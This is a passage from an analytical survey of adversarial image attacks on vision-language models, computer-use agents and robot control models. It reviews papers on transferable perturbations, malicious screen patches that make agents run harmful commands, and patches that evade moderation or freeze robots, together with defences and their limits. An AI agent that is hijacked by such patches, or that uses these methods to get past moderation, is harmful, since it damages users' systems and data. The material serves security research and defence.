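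Optimising images on more models helps here, unlike with jailbreaks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) optimised images on three CLIP encoders and succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.8% of trials, compared with 23% when they used one encoder. Different encoders apparently share enough structure for an attack optimised on several of them to transfer to other models.

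In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined that structure by measuring how similarly CLIP encoders and the encoders inside two open VLMs arrange the same 1,000 photographs relative to one another. The arrangements were similar across several late layers, and the similarity was not always greatest at the last layer, the one earlier attacks relied on. An attack that used a range of late layers averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 44.0% for an older method using the same three encoders.

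An attacker can do harm this way without any hidden instruction. Nie and colleagues asked two models to moderate images showing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original images but only 9.1% of the altered ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% and 1.0%. Letting the model reason for longer was not a reliable defence. With high reasoning effort, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 in the description test rose from 64% to 70%. Yuan and colleagues, who found little difference between models with and without reasoning, suggest that the attack takes effect during visual processing, before the reasoning starts.

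### How close is close enough?

All three image-matching studies measure success in nearly the same way. The target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o or another language model rates from 0 to 1 how similar the descriptions are in meaning. A score of about 0.5 is enough to count as success. On this scale, descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details score 0.5 to 0.7, and descriptions that mean almost the same thing score 1.

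Yuan and colleagues report what happens to their own attack at other thresholds:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |

The 0.9 threshold is probably too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ enough to miss it. But the usual threshold counts many partial successes. Yuan and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the similarity score. They took up to three main nouns from the description of each target picture and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. At least one noun appeared in 73% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and all of them appeared in only 20% to 28%.

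Nie and colleagues give examples of attacks that partly succeeded. They altered a picture of a toy fire engine to match one of geese on water. Most models reported geese or ducks, but often beside a colourful dock or boat, which seems to be what remained of the fire engine. When they altered a picture of a motorboat to match one of a flock of sheep, several models described sheep in a red vehicle, and some called the picture surreal. Like the captioning system that described a large bird next to a horse, these models added the attacker's subject but sometimes kept part of the original scene.

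That can be enough to get a violent picture past a moderator, but it would not reliably make a model read a particular false number from a chart. Yuan and colleagues say their method is not designed for text-heavy images such as screenshots.

### Smaller changes and cleaned images

Transfer also requires a more visible change than a white-box attack. Bailey and colleagues could make LLaVA output a fixed sentence with a perturbation budget of 4/255. At that budget, the transfer attack from Yuan and colleagues had an average success rate of 4.0% on three commercial models, compared with 28.3% at 8/255 and 60.0% at 16/255. The stronger attack from Nie and colleagues averaged 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255 on six models.

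Jia and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning the image before the model sees it, using six commercial models older than the five in their August test and 100 pairs of pictures for each. The attack's success rate fell from 85.5% with no defence to 68.8% on average. JPEG compression made little difference, lowering it only to 80.3%. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. DISCO, which rebuilds the picture with a learned model, reduced it most, to 58.7%. With 1,000 pairs and no defence, the same attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on the same models, so the 100 pairs were probably easy, and the size of the drop is more informative than the level.

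A light blur worked much better against the attack from Yuan and colleagues. It reduced the attack's success rate to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4, while JPEG compression left it at 48% or more on all three. This is a little surprising, because their method is designed to favour smooth changes, which should survive blurring. As with DiffPure, an attacker who expects the blur may be able to optimise the image to withstand it.

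### Building a patch from answers alone

The image-matching attacks above alter the whole picture, which an attacker can do to an uploaded file but not to a scene in front of someone else's camera. They also depend on open encoders that resemble the hidden one. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid both limits by altering only patches of the image and learning from the target model's answers. "Hard-label" means the attacker sees only the final text, not probabilities or gradients.

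HardPatch divides a picture into equal squares and blanks them out one at a time to see which affect the model's answer most. It then fills the most influential square with noise, tries small random variations, and shifts the noise toward those that bring the answer closer to the attacker's goal. If that fails, it moves on to the next square. The goal can be a particular text or just any answer other than the model's original one.

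Ai and colleagues report that the method works on a range of VLMs and datasets. Changing the model's answer is weak evidence of control, because the method starts with the squares whose removal already changes the answer most, and covering them with anything might change it too. Steering the model to a chosen text is stronger evidence. The attack also fits its patches to one picture and one question, so it lacks the toaster sticker's ability to work in scenes the attacker has never seen. It needs many near-identical queries to the target, which a provider could notice or limit.

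## What can a patch do to an assistant or robot that acts?

A chatbot's reply does nothing until someone acts on it, but a computer-use agent passes its reply to software that carries it out. Such an agent is a VLM that reads screenshots and operates a computer by clicks, keystrokes or code. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The email command in Bailey and colleagues' context-leaking hijack was only text, but an agent would send the email. Attacking an agent is also harder than attacking a chatbot, because the attacker usually controls only part of what the agent sees and the output has to be in a form the software accepts.

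### One seventh of a screen

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, put adversarial patches on computer screens and called them malicious image patches. They attacked agents in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. These agents repeat four steps:

1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. A screen parser finds the buttons, text and pictures, draws numbered boxes around them and describes them in a list.
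3. The VLM reads the boxed screenshot, the list, the user's request and notes on earlier steps, then writes a plan and some commands.
4. Software extracts the commands and runs them.

The patch was part of a desktop background or the picture in a social media post, and covered about one seventh of the screen. In slightly simplified form, the attack looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(f\big(p,\ q(l(s)+\delta)\big),\ y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s+\delta)=g(s)$$

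where s is the screenshot, g the parser, l(s) the screenshot with the parser's boxes drawn on it, q the step that shrinks it to the VLM's input size, p all the text the VLM reads, f the VLM, and y the commands the attacker wants. The change δ is zero outside the patch, stays within a perturbation budget, and uses whole numbers so that an ordinary image file can store it.

The objective is Behaviour Matching again. Gradients cannot pass through the parser, so the researchers ran it first and optimised the patch on the screenshot with its boxes already drawn. They chose a region with no boxes, since a box would cover part of the patch, and periodic checks during optimisation found that the parser never drew one there. They also replaced the shrinking step with an approximation that gradients can pass through.

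The attack had two payloads: one overloads the computer's memory and the other opens a website. The target y contained every command the attack needed, which took 33 tokens for one payload and 52 for the other. Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the VLM's output matched the target exactly. The table gives their results for an agent built on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The ranges cover both payloads and, except in the last row, both places for the patch.

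| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one screen | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One prompt, one screen | New prompts, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One prompt, one screen | Same prompt, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 prompts, 12 screens | New prompts and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 prompts, 12 screens | The same, with a new parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
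| 12 prompts, 12 screens | New screens, reached partway through a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A patch made for one screen failed on every other screen. Training on all combinations of 12 prompts and 12 screens fixed this, but took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single pair. But the new screens were not very different. On the desktop only the icons moved, and on the social media site the attacker's post always came first in the feed. The patch also stayed in the same place, which Bailey and colleagues had found much easier than letting it move.

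A patch optimised jointly on three Llama 3.2 models worked on all three more than 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family. Image hijacks also transfer poorly between chat models. An attacker therefore needs to know which VLM an agent uses and have its weights.

### Does the command actually run?

After a patch makes a model output the target text, a few more steps must succeed before the attack damages a computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks succeeded at each step. They placed patches on web pages they controlled and ran 600 trials across five open models, attacking each model with a patch optimised on it. The user's task was harmless, such as saving a short note from a terminal. The attacker's commands copied private files, changed settings, or deleted files and stopped services, all inside disposable virtual machines.

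The VLM produced the target text 84.5% of the time, the agent's software recognised it as the intended action 47.0% of the time, and the intended damage occurred 20.3% of the time. A command can fail because its format is wrong or because the wrong window is active when the agent types it. In some successful trials, the agent ran the malicious command and then returned to the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack.

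Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, achieved much higher success with a more modest goal. Their attack, WebMirage, makes a shopping or booking agent choose the attacker's item from a page of similar ones. The attacker controls one image, such as a product thumbnail. The agent picks from a numbered list of page elements, and the numbers can change whenever the page loads, so a patch trained to produce "click 21" would select whichever element had that number at the time.

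WebMirage rebuilds the page many times during optimisation, with different neighbours and positions, and each time targets the number assigned to the attacker's item. The toaster sticker's objective averaged over backgrounds for much the same reason. WebMirage also optimises only for the few tokens that the agent's software uses, ignoring the explanation around them. Over 2,250 tasks, the browser carried out the attacker's choice 91.9% of the time. The best of the earlier attacks that Han, Li and colleagues re-ran under the same rule averaged 17.4%.

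The gap between 20.3% and 91.9% probably comes more from the attackers' goals than from the patches. A shopping agent was about to click on a product anyway, while running an unrelated terminal command takes several correct steps that the agent had no other reason to take.

### A sticker in front of a robot

With robots, the patch is once more an object in the scene, as it was in 2017. Most of the attacks aim only to make the robot fail, and the usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Four recent attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs to know:

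- Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use only the weights of the encoders. Their patch pushes the image vectors away from their usual values and disturbs how they line up with the words of the instruction.
- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, use the model's internals but only the first few dozen frames of a run. The patch has to keep working on frames the attacker has not seen.
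- Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimise on one open VLA, OpenVLA, and rely on transfer to others.
- Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, need only the actions the target model returns. They start from an ordinary picture and use a diffusion model to keep the patch looking natural.

The table gives the share of simulated tasks that failed. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, while π0 and π0-FAST belong to a separate family.

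| Attack | Access | Target | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Encoder weights | OpenVLA | 25% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Encoder weights | π0 | 15% | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | Model internals, first 30 frames | OpenVLA | not given | 81% |
| Lu and colleagues | Another model's weights | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks | 2% | 94% |
| Lu and colleagues | Another model's weights | π0 | 8% | 14% |
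| Han, Yao and colleagues | Returned actions | OpenVLA | 24% | 86% |
| Han, Yao and colleagues | Returned actions | π0-FAST | 15% | 100% |

Patches transferred well between related models but barely at all between model families, as image jailbreaks did. An attacker can avoid this problem by querying the target model directly, but that takes about 205,000 queries per patch at the default setting. That many queries is plausible for someone who owns the same robot software, but much less so for someone attacking a monitored online service.

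Some of these failures would happen without optimisation, because irrelevant images easily disrupt OpenVLA. In tests by Han, Yao and colleagues, an ordinary picture in the same place raised its failure rate from 24% to 40%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a patch of random noise raised it from 25% to 47%. Optimised patches raise the failure rate further.

Only Wang and colleagues report a physical test with enough trials to give a success rate. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and fixed it upright facing the camera above a robot arm running OpenVLA. In 50 trials per condition, the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. Lu and colleagues tested a patch on a real robot whose model they had not optimised on, and the robot failed all nine attempts, three at each of three tasks. But when they trained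 the patch on footage of real robots and tested it in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 40% of its tasks, compared with 6% for a patch trained on simulated footage.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular. In the clearest example of control, Han, Yao and colleagues used a printed patch to freeze a robot arm while it was putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when they took the patch away and froze again when they put it back. They don't report the number of trials.

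The salience explanation for the toaster sticker may partly apply to robots. Xu and colleagues found that their patches tended to look like robot arms, and that the instruction's words drew the model's attention to the patch and away from the real arm and objects. They suggest that the vision encoder has overfitted to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training picture. If so, the patch may work because it has the features of a robot arm more strongly than the real arm does. π0 resisted the patches better, possibly because its training included wrist-camera views, but it also differs from OpenVLA in many other ways.

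### Would plain words do the job?

An attacker can also write an instruction on the screen and hope the agent obeys it. This needs no gradients, weights or knowledge of the model. The simplest version in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) is a product picture with the words "Choose this product" on it. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used injected instructions to take remote control of a computer that Anthropic's Claude was operating. They argue that filters are getting better at catching malicious text, which a patch doesn't contain.

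In WebMirage's tests, Han, Li and colleagues re-ran earlier attacks, including EIA, which adds persuasive written instructions to the page's code. EIA's average success rate was at most 17.4%, against 91.9% for optimised pixels. But the test favours pixels, because the attacker had the agent's code and the VLM's weights. Success also meant choosing a particular item, whereas EIA was designed to make agents type private information into the wrong box.

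For a commercial agent with hidden weights, the order could easily be reversed, with written instructions working better than patches. A patch that fails on a fourth Llama model is unlikely to work on an unrelated commercial one, while a written instruction can be used unchanged on any model that can read. To settle this, researchers would have to test both attacks on the same commercial agents with their safeguards switched on.

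There is less evidence about signs placed in front of robots. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the GCG text attack to change the wording of instructions to OpenVLA, which made 79% of simulated tasks fail. The attack required changing the user's own instruction, so the result does not show whether the robot would obey a written sign.

### A guarantee that needs labels

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a defence for image classifiers that comes with a proof. It starts from the idea that covering the patch restores the right answer. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries a set of masks large and numerous enough that at least one must cover the patch completely.

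If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, the program accepts that label. If not, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and adds each possible second mask in turn. It accepts the minority label if the classifier still gives that label under every second mask. If no minority label passes this test, the program accepts the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, which can be checked in advance. If someone then adds a patch, the classifier still gives the correct label when one mask covers the patch, wherever the second mask goes. The program therefore keeps the correct label if it is in the minority. A wrong label in the minority comes from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. The program discards it because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. For an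 image that passes the check, no patch of the assumed size can change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. With no attack, accuracy was 83.9%, compared with about 55% for earlier certified defences. Their defence has to run the classifier once for every mask, and more often when the resulting labels differ.

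All of this depends on telling whether two outputs are the same. Two good descriptions of one photograph rarely match word for word, so a VLM's outputs would seem to differ even on clean images. A second model could compare their meanings, but then the guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy. A web agent that picks a numbered item produces something like a label, which is easier to compare. Even so, a mask may hide the button the user needs, and a mask big enough to cover one seventh of the screen would hide many buttons.

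### Protecting robots

Without a proof, defenders have to rely on tests. Simple image cleaning does little to protect robots. Under Wang and colleagues' attack, JPEG compression lowered the failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%.

Three other defences do better. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder on patched images so that its vectors stay close to those for the clean scene. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks the camera's view against the position measured by the robot's own sensors, and intervenes when the two don't match. *RECLAIM* (2026) treats suspicious areas of the image without changing the model, guided by the model's attention and its uncertainty about the next action. The table gives the share of tasks completed under attack.

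| Defence | Attacks | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder | Three, on OpenVLA | 0–3% | 22–39% |
| Position check | Three, on OpenVLA | 0–2% | 61–63% |
| *RECLAIM* | UADA, an older white-box attack | 0% | 53% |

OpenVLA completes about three quarters of LIBERO tasks with no patch in view, so the position check restores most of the performance lost to the attacks, and the check's developers report no loss on clean images. The retrained encoder lowers success on clean tasks by about 1.5 percentage points, and its protection is uneven. After it was trained on Xu and colleagues' own patches, UADA became the most damaging of the three attacks. On the longest tasks, the robot still failed at least 87% of the time under every attack.

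A defence also needs to act quickly, because a robot that has gone wrong may be unable to recover even after the patch is gone. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) found that an undefended model finished only two of 26 long tasks (7.7%) after the patch was gone, compared with 93.3% when there had been no patch. Training on patched images raised recovery to between 41% and 49% if the defence stepped in after one short batch of movements, but waiting for five batches substantially reduced the benefit. The frozen arm in the bread demonstration did recover, probably because it had stopped in a position from which it could continue.

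### Checking the action without the image

Another defence is to check what an agent is about to do. Aichberger and colleagues propose a verifier that reads only the user's request and the agent's next actions, so a patch on the screen cannot affect it directly. They did not build or test one, so its rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. It would also add a check before every action.

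Such a verifier should work well when the action has nothing to do with the request. If the user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent opens a terminal to copy private files, the mismatch is obvious from the text alone. The verifier would be less effective against WebMirage, where the user asks the agent to buy something and the agent clicks on the wrong product. Only someone who can see the page would know that the product is wrong. The verifier is also vulnerable because the patch can dictate the agent output it reads. An attacker might add a comment to the commands explaining why the user needs them. Giving the verifier only the bare commands would make this harder.

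Han, Li and colleagues tested three existing agent-level defences against WebMirage and found they had little effect. Defences they adapted to the attack reduced its success only when they also made the agent substantially worse at ordinary tasks. Aichberger and colleagues expect a similar trade-off from blurring or cropping screenshots, because an agent has to read small text and find small buttons. For now, they advise people either not to use these agents or to run them in a virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.
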